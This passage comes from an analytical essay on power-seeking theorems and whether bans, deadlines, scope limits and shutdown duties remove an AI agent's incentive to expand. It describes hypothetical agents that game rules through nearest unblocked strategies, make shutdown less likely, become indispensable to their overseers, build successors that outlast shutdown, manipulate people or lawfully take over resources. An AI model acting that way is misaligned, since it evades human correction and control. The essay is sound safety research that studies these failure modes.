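This is about 3 percent at γ = 0.9, 49 percent at γ = 0.99, and 67 percent as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, the best end state beyond Expand has to be almost three times as good as the best alternative to be worth the wait. At γ = 0.99, it only has to be 11 percent better.

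The same formula works for other delays:

| Extra steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 65% | 66% |
| 10 | 3% | 49% | 65% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% | 3% | 49% |

An agent with γ = 0.999 discounts a 100-step delay about as much as an agent with γ = 0.99 discounts a 10-step delay. A designer who relies on a rule to slow expansion therefore has to know how patient the agent is.

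When the delay makes expansion unattractive, the goals for which Expand was best split between Modest and Stop in proportion to the number of end states each option leads to. At γ = 0.9, Stop is best for 32 percent of goals, up from 11 percent with no delay. The delay also matters more if every end state has a high reward, because the agent gives up more reward while it travels. With rewards between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the share of goals for which Expand is best at γ = 0.99 falls from 49 to 34 percent.

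Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover such cases, because the detour means the futures after the two moves no longer line up in time. Theorem 6.13 still applies, but only to an agent that ignores the delay.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The running example is small enough to list every route to Expand. In the real world, a designer who forbids one route may not know the others. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose best plan is X and whose designers add a penalty meant to exclude X. The next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty.

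The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine and, after the programmers penalize a longer list of drugs, a new one that isn't on the list. When they penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty appears to work until the AI finds more options. Finally, it becomes capable enough to prevent further corrections and notices it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

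Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that it keeps searching when one plan is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighboring plans. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because if a program may not play in the center, we can check the whole board and confirm that no other square is almost the center. The running example also fails this condition, which is why its bans work as intended.

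Each new penalty in the happiness story gives the first result in the test, because another route to the outcome remains open. The story is about a bad goal and the power-seeking theorems are about most goals, but the number of routes matters in both. Suppose a list of prohibitions has a 99 percent chance of covering any particular route to Expand, independently of the others. The list would have a 90 percent chance of closing all of ten routes, but less than a 1 percent chance of closing all of 500. Independence is a pessimistic assumption for broad rules, since a ban on all deception, for example, closes every route that involves deception at once.

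In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also treats the number of routes to takeover as important. He writes that the worry is greatest when an AI could take over in so many ways that plenty remain after we remove all those that involve lying, but he doesn't think we should assume that AIs will be in that situation. Designers can also restrict an AI's environment and capabilities, which leaves fewer routes for its motives to rule out.

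Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. The difference shows when an agent discovers a new action. If *A* is the set of actions it knows about, *B* a blacklist and *W* a whitelist, the permitted actions are

- *A* without *B*, under the blacklist
- the overlap of *A* and *W*, under the whitelist.

An agent that learns a new action on neither list can take it under the blacklist but not under the whitelist. Learning can therefore raise the POWER of an agent with a blacklist even if nobody relaxes its rules.

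A whitelist can exclude the best available action. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, illustrates this with an AI that has four possible actions. Under its moral rules, the first is quite good, the second is quite bad, and the other two are unrated. If the AI disregards morality and chooses among all four on some other basis, it won't reliably behave well. If it chooses only from the two it can evaluate, it may miss something much better than either.

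### Bans on killing, theft and deceit

Many people would begin with bans on killing, theft and deceit. An agent bound by these can still earn and invest money, rent computers, hire people, make honest arguments and become useful enough that others give it responsibilities. The bans do rule out some outcomes, such as owning what nobody would willingly sell. But they mostly restrict how the agent acquires things rather than what it can have, so for a patient agent the test will often give the first result or a mild form of the second.

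*Context dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue between AI Alignment Forum contributors Gillen and mattmacdermott, discusses an AI system that is running a six-month research project and realizes it needs more computing power. The system finds some graphics processors on a server and tries several ways to get access: searching for login credentials, asking people for permission, sending them deceptive messages, and exploiting a program to give itself more privileges. Bans on theft and deceit rule out the deceptive messages and any unauthorized access, but the system can still ask for permission and will get the same processors if the owners agree.

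The incentive disappears only if the permitted routes lead to no more outcomes than the agent can reach without expanding, or take too long to be worth it. This might be true of an agent that nobody will trade with, or one surrounded by competitors who acquire everything first. It is less likely for an agent whose work people want to buy, because the more useful the agent is, the faster it can expand without breaking any of the three rules.

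An agent might also try to get around the bans by using an AI that isn't bound by them. Carlsmith warns that designers who make one AI averse to lying also need to ensure that it doesn't create a second AI to lie on its behalf. If the ban covers only the agent's own statements, the agent is allowed to build the second AI and achieve through it whatever lying can achieve. A ban on creating such AIs would still let the agent hire people who are already willing to lie, so the rule has to cover both.

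### Limits on time and scope

Some proposals restrict how far ahead an agent cares about results. This changes the agent's goal and not the actions it may take, but it interacts with prohibitions. Suppose that each step is a month, that the permitted route to Expand takes ten months longer than the direct routes to Stop and Modest, and that the agent adds up its monthly rewards until a deadline without discounting them. If it could spend *N* months at an end state by a direct route, it can spend only *N* − 10 there after expanding. The share of goals that favor Expand is

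(2/3) · (1 − 10/*N*)³

when *N* is at least 10, and zero when it is smaller. For *N* = 12 it is 0.3 percent, for *N* = 60 it is 39 percent, and for *N* = 120 it is 51 percent.

Together, the deadline and the ban on the direct route remove the incentive completely if *N* is 10 or less, but neither would remove it alone. Without the ban, Expand takes no longer than the alternatives and is best for two-thirds of goals under any deadline that leaves time to reach an end state. Without the deadline, an agent that values the future as much as the present accepts the delay the ban causes.

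The deadline works less well if only the final result counts. An agent that wants as much money as possible on December 31 gives up nothing by spending ten months on preparation, provided it finishes in time. In the example, Expand would again be best for two-thirds of goals once *N* exceeded 10.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems with short horizons could do a lot of useful work, including monitoring other systems for suspicious behavior and helping with alignment research. He expects people will also want AI systems that pursue results over years, though he sees no strong commercial reason to build ones that care about the whole future of the universe. For a system with a horizon of several years, a deadline removes the incentive to seek power only if every permitted way of gaining it takes that long.

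A limit on scope can remove the larger set of outcomes directly. In the dialogue about the research project, mattmacdermott describes a system that does the research with the resources people have allocated to it and passes up opportunities to advance the project by other methods. It may know how to take over the server but see no reason to. Gillen compares this to an agent with a rule against every strategy for gaining control of more processors. This rule is stronger than a ban on theft because it also excludes asking for processors, buying them or renting them.

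In the running example, a scope limit that rules out Expand has the same effect as masking it, so two-thirds of goals still favor avoiding shutdown. To remove that incentive as well, the task would need to have only one possible ending, so that finishing and stopping each led to one outcome.

A designer also has to check combinations of permitted actions. An agent allowed to write programs, send messages and spend a small budget may be able to set up a business and rent a data center, though neither is on the list of permitted actions. The incentive to expand disappears only if no sequence of permitted actions leads to the larger set of options.

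### Bans on particular outcomes

A ban on an outcome closes every route to it, including those nobody has thought of. If an agent may never control a power grid, the ban applies whether the agent would have bought the grid, hacked it or accepted it as a gift. Such bans always reduce what the agent can reach, so they can't give the first result in the test.

A constraint reduces the incentive less when many similar outcomes remain. Suppose Expand led to 100 end states instead of six. It would then be best for 100 of every 103 goals, or 97 percent. Banning half of its end states would lower this to 50 of every 53, or 94 percent. The designer would have to ban 98 of the 100 to bring Expand level with Modest. Similarly, banning heroin in the happiness story has little effect because cocaine serves that AI's goal almost as well.

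Arbital explains why people underestimate this difficulty. "Poisonous" is one word that we apply without much thought, but the boundary between poisonous and non-poisonous molecules is very complicated, and a list of examples is unlikely to capture all of it. A ban on "outcomes like this one" has a similar problem unless the agent shares the designer's sense of which outcomes are alike.

A designer could avoid lists by limiting power itself, perhaps with a rule that forbids any move to a state with POWER above 2/3. In the running example with uniform rewards, this rule excludes Expand's junction, at 6/7, and permits Modest's, at exactly 2/3. It would still work if someone built a new route to Expand, because it depends on what the agent could do from there. But the agent or its designers would have to estimate POWER in a world much larger than the example, and an estimate that missed some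 of the options would let the agent exceed the limit. The rule also doesn't make Stop better than Modest.

### A duty to obey a shutdown order

In its simplest version, a duty to shut down on command makes switching off the agent's only permitted action once an authorized person gives the order. The agent has no choice at that point, but it can still make choices before the order is given.

Suppose the order arrives at the start state with probability *q*. If it arrives, the agent has to take Stop. Otherwise it chooses freely among Stop, Modest and Expand. Let *o* be the reward of the end state beyond Stop and *M* the highest reward among all nine end states. The agent's expected average reward is

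*q* · *o* + (1 − *q*) · *M*.

For eight-ninths of goals, the best end state is reached through Modest or Expand, and a lower *q* is strictly better. For the remaining ninth, *o* and *M* are equal and *q* makes no difference, so no goal favors a higher *q*. With uniform rewards, *o* averages 0.5 and *M* averages 0.9, so the average over goals is 0.9 − 0.4*q*. If the agent could first take a permitted action that cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.1, the average would rise from 0.70 to 0.86.

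The share of goals that favor making the order less likely equals the share that favored avoiding Stop without the duty. Because of the duty, an agent that would have gained by ignoring the order now gains by preventing it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026, preprint) makes the general argument that if an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, the possibility that people will override it lowers the expected success of almost any goal. The agent then has an incentive to reduce that possibility if it has a worthwhile way to do so, and what Clark calls a "regret" if it has none. Clark mentions four possible responses: removing the people who hold the veto, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, and influencing them. Bans on killing and deceit rule out removing them and some ways of influencing them, and compliance is what the designers wanted. But the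 agent could still become indispensable, and people may then be unable to switch it off even though it would obey the order.

Clark adds that giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't solve this. An agent that wants people to be well off has no reason to destroy them, but it may still manipulate the few who can switch it off. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to those few counts only in proportion to their number. In a population of a million equally well-off people, wiping out the welfare of ten overseers would lower the total by one part in 100,000, and the agent might easily expect to make up the loss. A side constraint against manipulating overseers forbids even one act of manipulation, however many other people there are.

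To close the gap, a designer could also prohibit the agent from doing anything that changes the probability of a shutdown order. All the permitted actions then lead to the same *q*, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one for its effect on the order. But taken literally, this forbids most of what an agent might do, because how well it does its work affects how inclined people are to switch it off. Prohibiting only actions whose purpose is to influence the order would spare ordinary work, but a Markov decision process doesn't represent purposes, so two actions with the same effects are equivalent in it. A ban on particular means, such as lies, threats and lobbying the overseers, is easier to write down, but the agent could still make a shutdown order less likely by becoming indispensable.

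Even a perfect ban on influencing *q* does not cover *o*, which measures how well the agent's goal fares after shutdown. Suppose the agent can build a successor that takes over when the agent switches off and can reach either of the two end states beyond Modest. The best available reward after an order is then the highest of three rewards instead of just *o*, and its average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With *q* fixed at 0.5, the overall average rises from 0.70 to 0.825, and two-thirds of goals favor building the successor. The agent has obeyed its duty and has not changed the order's probability, but switching it off no longer stops what the overseers wanted to stop.

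A ban on leaving behind successors or running processes would block that channel too. Carlsmith thinks an adequate approach to safe instruction-following would already rule out creating disobedient successors, among other behaviors. An agent that expects a shutdown may still hurry to make lasting changes before the order comes, and a rule against this would have to distinguish changes that people want, like finishing a bridge, from those they don't.

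The wording of the duty also matters. Carlsmith describes an agent that checks whether each action follows its instructions, and that obeys even an order that will stop it from obeying later ones, such as an order to shut down. An agent that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over time would have a reason to refuse to shut down, since it can't follow any once it is off. The shutdown duty therefore has to require obedience to the current order, rather than as much obedience as possible over time. But if the agent must also stay able to receive the order, it may need a working radio and a reserve of electrical power, just as any agent with a positive duty may need resources to carry it out.

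Another way to remove the incentive is to change what the agent wants. An agent that received enough extra reward on shutdown to make up the difference between *M* and *o* would be indifferent to whether the order came. Clark notes that his argument doesn't apply to an agent that is uncertain about its goal and treats an order as information about it. Such an agent prefers to leave the decision to the people in charge if they are sufficiently rational and certain other conditions hold. His argument also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. In one shutdown proposal, Thornley deliberately gives agents preferences of this kind.

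### Whether an agent can game every injunction

On AI alignment forums, people disagree about whether a capable agent would find a way around any rule of this sort. Pessimists argue that the agent will choose whichever permitted plan best serves its goal. For example, suppose a very persuasive assistant must ask its owner before making a large purchase. It will always ask, and it will choose the wording most likely to get a yes. If it has a thousand wordings, with chances of approval drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a wording picked at random succeeds half the time, while the best one succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time on average. The owner's approval then provides little protection, even though the assistant has obeyed the rule.

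Opponents of this view reply that an agent can use all its intelligence to judge whether a new plan violates the spirit of a rule, rather than treating the rule as a fixed list that stands in its way. An honest person does something similar when she recognizes a misleading statement she has never come across before, and she does not have to maximize her own honesty to do it. If they are right, the assistant would reject the most persuasive wording because it would see that the wording defeats the purpose of asking.

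The pessimists reply that some rules lack a clear spirit. If an agent can predict how the owner will answer each wording of a question, it is hard to say what deferring to the owner would mean. They add that the agent's concept of honesty may have odd exceptions that any outside observer would recognize as dishonest, and that a search for the best permitted plan may find those exceptions. Following the spirit of a rule also requires the agent to understand what the rule is for. If the agent then begins to promote that purpose, the constraint has become a goal, and the agent has the usual reasons to gain power.

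Gillen and mattmacdermott show that the two sides can agree on part of this. Gillen, who expects highly capable AI systems to be strongly goal-directed, accepts that a system with deontological constraints could exist and remain stable, because the constraints would be as much a part of its goals as the outcome. But he doubts they would be easier to instill than the right goal. In the discussion of Arbital's entry, a commenter named Paul agrees that maximizing a goal while penalizing bad solutions one by one looks doomed, so he expects sensible designers to build something else. The reply is that advanced systems will probably search a rich space of plans for the best one, whatever their designers intended. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the instructions. He thinks people can identify many of the most dangerous behaviors in advance, and may be able to tell an AI to accept correction in general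 instead of listing every way of resisting it.

The test gives each side some support. A rule that names particular methods usually leaves similar ones available, so the pessimists are right that it mostly changes how the agent seeks power. A rule that excludes every plan with a certain property can also put some outcomes out of reach, if the agent recognizes that property reliably. But an agent can gain power without gaming anything. As Carlsmith observes, the traditional argument implies that an AI with enough routes to power will take over even if it conforms perfectly to human moral ideals, by a route that those ideals allow.

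## Whether agents bound by duties escape instrumental convergence

The traditional argument for takeover seems to concern agents that will do anything to achieve their goals, and an agent with duties will not. This suggests a short argument that duty-bound agents are exempt:

1. Instrumental convergence assumes an agent that takes any effective means to its goals.
2. An agent bound by duties refuses some effective means.
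3. So instrumental convergence does not apply to an agent bound by duties.

An agent with side constraints refuses some effective means by definition. The argument therefore depends on what convergence assumes, and on what it would mean to escape it. Someone who accepts the argument might conclude any of the following:

- Duty-bound agents do not value power.
- Duty-bound agents do not seek power by wrongful means.
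- Duty-bound agents do not gain dangerous amounts of power.

Using wrongful means, gaining power over others, and wanting power are independent of one another. A shoplifter uses wrongful means but threatens nobody's way of life. A trader can buy every well in a desert without stealing or lying, and everyone who lives there will then depend on him for water. Someone with no interest in power may inherit a throne.

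The argument also has a gap. A proof doesn't cover an agent that fails to meet one of its assumptions, but the proof's conclusion may still be true of that agent for other reasons.

### What convergence assumes

Tarsney states the assumption explicitly. He represents a choice situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events branch toward final outcomes. His agent maximizes expected utility, so at each choice it takes the branch with the best prospects, whatever it did earlier. Tarsney acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption, but it concerns what instrumental rationality means, not what the agent wants.

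This agent will take any branch in the tree if it is effective enough. But the modeler decides which branches the tree contains. Pruning every branch that the agent's duties forbid has the same effect as action masking, and Tarsney's framework covers the pruned tree too, provided every choice keeps at least one branch. A tree needs no added memory for duties about the past, because only one path leads to each point. (Pruning can't directly represent a limit on total expected violation, which applies to the whole strategy.)

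Premise 1 is therefore true only if "any effective means" is short for "any effective means in the model", and a duty-bound agent can also fit that description. The pruning argument and numerical examples in this section follow from the definitions or stated assumptions, except where the text names an author.

### Whether duty-bound agents value power

Another defense of the escape argument is that instrumental convergence depends on the mistaken view that the only reason to do anything is to promote some end. A person who keeps a promise, for example, doesn't usually do it to increase the amount of promise-keeping in the world.

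Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what convergence does presuppose. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

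Sharadin accepts the view of instrumental reasons in Bostrom's argument and notes that almost everyone else does too. But the view covers only instrumental reasons. Some philosophers also claim that all practical reasons are instrumental, but Bostrom's argument doesn't need that claim. An agent can have an instrumental reason to take some money and also a duty not to take it. It would lack the instrumental reason only if money could serve none of its goals.

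Defenders of duty have relied on convergence themselves. On a common interpretation that Sharadin reports, Kant argued that we have a duty to sometimes help others, because limited beings will need help whatever their goals. John Rawls based his principles of justice partly on "primary goods", which people want whatever they think a good life is.

Sharadin objects to the claim about extreme resources. On the usual account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, which requires a baseline for comparison. One proposed baseline is doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job if he does nothing, but will lose it if he does anything, even send a polite email. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin considers two other baselines, finds similar problems, and concludes that an act promotes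 a goal only compared with a specific alternative. Bostrom's claim is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative to acquiring extreme resources, and Sharadin argues that completing it doesn't yield the alarming conclusion.

This is a reasonable demand, and the power-seeking theorems partly meet it because they compare one action with another. In the running example, Expand leads to a better long-run result than Stop for six-sevenths of goals, and a better one than Modest for three-quarters. If a rule forbids five of the six exits beyond Expand, the share for Expand over Modest falls to one-third. So duties change these comparisons, but the comparisons are still meaningful. Sharadin's objection applies equally to agents without duties, so it doesn't show that duties let agents escape instrumental convergence.

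He adds in a note that these instrumental reasons, even if they exist, are probably very weak. This matters more for an agent with scruples, because a weak reason is enough to make a pure maximizer act if nothing counts against the act, but it may not outweigh even a mild aversion to it.

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, distinguishes an agent's ambition from its inhibition. Ambition is how much the agent values the world it expects after taking over, leaving aside what it has to do to get there. Inhibition is how much it dislikes the acts needed to take over. Carlsmith likens inhibitions to deontological constraints. For example, you might want a bank's money but be unwilling to steal it.

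A duty not to steal limits how an agent may pursue its goals but doesn't make those goals less ambitious. The usual argument for power-seeking requires only that some of the agent's motivation concerns results in the world. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants to act as a hypothetical judge would approve. The approval is not a result in the world, but if the judge would tell the AI to bring about some result, power becomes useful to the AI.

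An agent may still have little ambition for reasons unrelated to duty. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Even without a rule against killing, that person may not want a radioactive wasteland. He also imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with her family. A month-long campaign of hacking and construction would let her check the paperclip again and again, but she would miss that week.

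An agent might also have no overall goal and instead be moved by a trait, such as loyalty, that it tries to express in its actions. It would still need to plan. To give a friend a good birthday, it has to book a room and order a cake, and it chooses between rooms by their likely effect on the party. But it wants only the means it needs for the occasion, and it needs very few for a birthday party. Such an agent comes closer to not valuing power than one bound by a list of prohibitions. A mistake in the trait may also do less damage than a mistake in a goal, because an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong result may push it to an extreme, while one with a slightly wrong idea of loyalty may only treat its friends a little oddly.

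How much reason a loyal agent has to seek power depends on what it takes loyalty to require. If it tries to be as loyal as possible over its whole existence, loyalty has become a goal, and the agent has the usual reasons to gain power. If it simply acts loyally on each occasion, it has no such general reason. But acting loyally on a particular occasion can require a great deal of power, for instance if the friend it is loyal to has a powerful enemy.

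### Whether they seek power by wrongful means

Thorstad draws a related distinction between two claims in Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others.

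He uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds in his case. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

The example supports the claim that agents with scruples don't seek power by wrongful means. But Thorstad explains it by saying that he has several values, which is not the same as having a side constraint. An agent could combine these values in a single utility function and maximize it. If it counts a robbery as a loss of 100 and every thousand dollars as a gain of 1, it will leave small banks alone but rob any bank that holds more than $100,000, provided it is sure to get away with it. Such an agent has decent values but still uses whatever means score highest. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, though he wouldn't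 abandon them even for a great gain.

Elsewhere in the paper, he calls the dangerous version of this *rapid swamping*. An agent is prone to rapid swamping if it values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh how bad it considers disempowering humanity. A large enough gain can outweigh any finite aversion, but not an absolute duty.

Barrington argues for absolute duties by asking what we should think on learning that an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people. It may have correctly worked out that we would want this, or it may be misaligned. Suppose that beforehand we had put the chance of the first at one in a million, and the chance that the AI was misaligned in a way that would make it want this at one in a thousand. The odds are now a thousand to one that it is misaligned. An absolute prohibition on such killings will therefore almost always improve its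 behavior, whatever has gone wrong with its goals.

The same reasoning gives much weaker support for prohibiting ordinary ways of gaining power. Suppose we learn that the AI wants to rent more computers. If there was an even chance that we would want this, and again a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misalignment that would make the AI want it, the odds are five hundred to one that it is doing what we want. Barrington's safeguard works for acts that we can confidently condemn in advance, which excludes most of the lawful steps by which an agent gains power.

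Absolute duties also protect people from an agent whose beliefs about value are correct. Barrington imagines that the resources that keep a hundred people happy could instead support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. A system that maximizes welfare would make the exchange. Its designers could try to prevent this by teaching it that humans are more valuable than any number of such beings, but Barrington expects that a capable learner would either discover that this is false or draw strange conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA is what matters, and replace people with creatures that have human DNA but no experiences. An agent with a duty not to replace people needs no such false belief, because it can refuse the exchange even if it judges that the exchange would be an improvement.

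Barrington also applies the idea to shutdown. Many proposals try to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, which he considers nearly impossible to achieve. An agent with absolute duties doesn't need to be indifferent. It prefers that nobody press the button, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and a duty to comply if someone presses it.

Barrington therefore concedes that this agent still wants to stay switched on. His proposal supports the claim about wrongful means but is incompatible with the claim that duty-bound agents don't value power. He also says that such systems "will be motivated to find loopholes in their duties", so their designers must specify the duties precisely and successfully instill them through training. In a note, he warns that an AI forbidden to kill people might make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

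One design Barrington suggests shows where the motive to find loopholes would come from. It pairs a maximizer, which looks for the most rewarding plan, with a vetoer, which rejects any plan that has an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The maximizer can affect the world only through the vetoer, so it learns which plans will pass. Barrington points out that it will stop assigning value to plans it expects the vetoer to reject. Among the plans that pass, however, it is still an ordinary maximizer, and the argument for instrumental convergence applies directly.

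Duties also might not last. Some writers argue that any sufficiently advanced agent will come to maximize expected utility, because agents that don't can be led through a series of choices that leaves them certain to be worse off. If so, a duty-bound agent would escape convergence only for a while. Barrington replies that an absolutist who passes up a better outcome to keep a duty has lost nothing by its own standards. In training, the reward can also depend on what the agent did, so it gains nothing by dropping its duties. Tarsney, who uses expected utility throughout his paper, also doubts that optimization must produce maximizers.

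Some inhibitions are less secure than duties in Barrington's sense. According to Carlsmith, an inhibition can fail to stop an agent if the agent finds a plan that avoids it or wants the result enough to override it. He also distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses, such as a considered policy of honesty, from those it would remove if it could, such as a phobia it thinks irrational. An agent with an unendorsed inhibition against lying might refuse to lie but later ask to be retrained to remove the inhibition.

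### Duties that give an agent a reason to interfere

An agent can be dangerous even if nobody wants to remove its duties. D'Alessandro argues that an AI could faithfully follow a respectable deontological theory and still threaten human survival. In his cases, power is a way to carry out a particular duty. He doesn't argue from instrumental convergence or ask whether most goals favor power.

His main target is moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. This view has awkward consequences for having children. A new person will experience both pains and pleasures. If causing the pains counts as harming and causing the pleasures as benefiting, then having a child is permissible only if the expected benefits are far greater than the expected harms. Suppose the benefits in a typical life are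 five times the harms. Then having children is permissible if harms count twice as much as benefits, but not if they count ten times as much.

D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that such principles require us to do as little as possible. Everyday acts slightly change when people conceive children, and so which people come to exist. Anyone who acts therefore helps to cause all the harms in those lives, while someone who does nothing merely allows harms to happen. (Mogensen and MacAskill's aim is to put pressure on these principles, not to recommend inaction.)

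D'Alessandro considers the possibility that an AI that accepted these conclusions might switch itself off. But shutdown reliably ensures compliance, even with a pure prohibition, only if the AI doesn't regard its successors' actions as its own. Someone could modify it and switch it on again, and it might foresee that people will use a later version or copy of it to help settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds.

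What the AI does next depends on the form of its duty. Suppose it minimizes the total number of its own violations, and compares about 10^10 people alive now with perhaps 10^23 future lives that it might help create. If each life counts as one violation, eliminating everyone alive today would mean fewer expected violations as long as the chance of those future lives were greater than one in ten trillion. D'Alessandro notes that several prominent philosophers accept a duty to violate fewer rights now to avoid violating more later. A pluralist theory like W. D. Ross's, which weighs duties against each other, could support the same choice if the duty not to create suffering people outweighed the duty not to harm existing ones.

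A side constraint on the agent's present acts blocks this route, but it may not block milder ones. D'Alessandro suggests that some theories might permit an AI to sterilize people by nonlethal means, and that all of them presumably permit it to argue for its view. A superhumanly persuasive AI would need to convince only a small group of leaders who could get everyone else to follow.

The other theories he examines have different weaknesses. Contractualism forbids acts that violate principles nobody could reasonably reject, and people would surely reject a principle that requires their extinction. But if the AI is certain of its own principles, it may count their objections as unreasonable. The AI could also derive the ban on having children directly from the requirement of consent, since nobody can consent in advance to being born.

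On non-aggregative theories, numbers don't matter in the usual way, so a million deaths are no greater harm than one. Some defenders propose that someone who must choose between saving a few and saving many should toss a coin weighted by the numbers. If the choice were between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. This indifference to scale is dangerous, but it gives the AI no particular reason to gain power.

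D'Alessandro's cases show that duties don't guarantee safety, but we can infer little from them about duty-bound agents in general. An agent whose only duties are not to kill, steal or deceive has no duty that would lead it to campaign against childbearing. The cases do show that a duty can give an agent a reason to gain power that its goal did not. He also points out that people would probably reject a version of their moral theory if they found that it condoned extinction, and that we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

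### Whether they gain dangerous amounts of power

The argument for existential catastrophe needs what Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is much stronger than Goal Pursuit. Most people sometimes pursue money, but fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world.

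According to the remark about his salary, a person with scruples still pursues money by permitted means, which counts against the claim that such people don't value power. His salary is harmless because it is small and because other people limit what he can do with it. His scruples against robbery don't limit how much money he would accept, and an AI that earned a million salaries under the same scruples might not be harmless.

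Thorstad notes that convergence claims usually omit the amount. The theorems have the same limitation, since they compare two actions and don't say how far an agent will go if it can keep expanding. To see what the answer depends on, suppose an agent has to prepare before it learns its goal, and each end state that it keeps available costs it *c* in reward per step. With *n* end states and uniform rewards, it can expect a best reward of *n*/(*n* + 1), so adding one more is worthwhile only if

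1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) > *c*.

If *c* is 0.01, the agent stops at 9 end states, and if *c* is 0.0001, it stops at 99, so it seeks more than one in both cases. A duty that raised *c* from 0.0001 to 0.01 by ruling out the low-*c* ways of keeping options open would reduce the number from 99 to 9 without setting any limit on power.

Carlsmith similarly thinks the classic arguments about takeover depend heavily on the premise that an attempt would almost certainly succeed. For example, Bostrom imagines an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has succeeded. Suppose that the AI is already 99.9 percent sure the paperclip exists, that a successful takeover would make it 99.999 percent sure, and that a failed attempt would get the paperclip destroyed. The attempt then makes sense only if it is more than about 99.9 percent likely to succeed.

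Carlsmith thinks that if an AI could succeed only by a few routes, such as hacking data centers and lying to people, fairly imprecise training against such behavior might be enough in some cases. He also says designers can add only so many inhibitions, because an AI with too many couldn't do useful work.

In a comment on the post, one reader argues that lawful routes make violent ones unattractive, because wars are expensive and an AI might lose, while an AI that owned its labor could sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. Another reader replies that a lawful takeover can be disastrous too. AIs might legally lobby for permission to run self-replicating factories on the ocean floor, whose waste heat would eventually boil the sea. The first reader would count that as violence, but an agent's duty not to kill would rule out the factories only if it covered foreseeable deaths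 from pollution as well as direct attacks.

Duties that give owners wide freedom leave an agent the most room to gain power without breaking them. D'Alessandro considers libertarian theories, such as Nozick's, that are based on self-ownership. These may avoid some of the problems about having children, since it is less obvious that creating a person uses her in a way the theory forbids. But he raises an old concern about people who acquire the whole supply of something everyone needs, or who sell essential drugs at prices the sick can't afford. In a note, he imagines an AI that acquires much of the Earth's vital resources by permitted means and refuses to sell them cheaply, in order to make having children too expensive. Many libertarians would limit property rights in some such cases, but he finds it unclear which of their principles would prevent catastrophe while still protecting self-ownership.

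Tarsney lists three reasons why an AI's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. People's loss of control could be a catastrophe in itself, the AI could use its power for a terrible final goal, or it could do terrible things to get power. Duties against killing, theft and deceit mainly address the third. They also still bind the agent after it has gained power, so it couldn't kill people to turn them into paperclips. But they don't forbid it from becoming people's only employer, landlord and supplier. If it has no duty to leave people able to refuse its terms, they could lose control of their future without the agent ever violating its duties.

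## How far the results predict trained agents

An agent that lawfully becomes everyone's landlord is a possibility, and the theorems alone can't tell us how likely it is. They concern optimal policies for goals that nobody chose, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the theory to learned, real-world policies. To predict that a system somebody builds will seek power, we also have to assume that

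- training gives the system something like a goal
- the goal is about as likely to be one member of its orbit as another
- the system pursues the goal well enough to find the actions that serve it
- its real options resemble the options in the model.

Constraints affect these assumptions because the same training usually has to teach a system both its goal and its constraints. The calculations below about Stop, Modest and Expand follow from the definitions and are not in the published papers.

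### Keeping options open and disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe depends on, a fault he calls premise shifting. The theorems are about agents tending to keep options open and avoid shutdown, while the argument depends on agents being willing to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already pursuing something terrible, but not why the agent would pursue it. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is a good position from which to pursue a goal, and Thorstad points out that the goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

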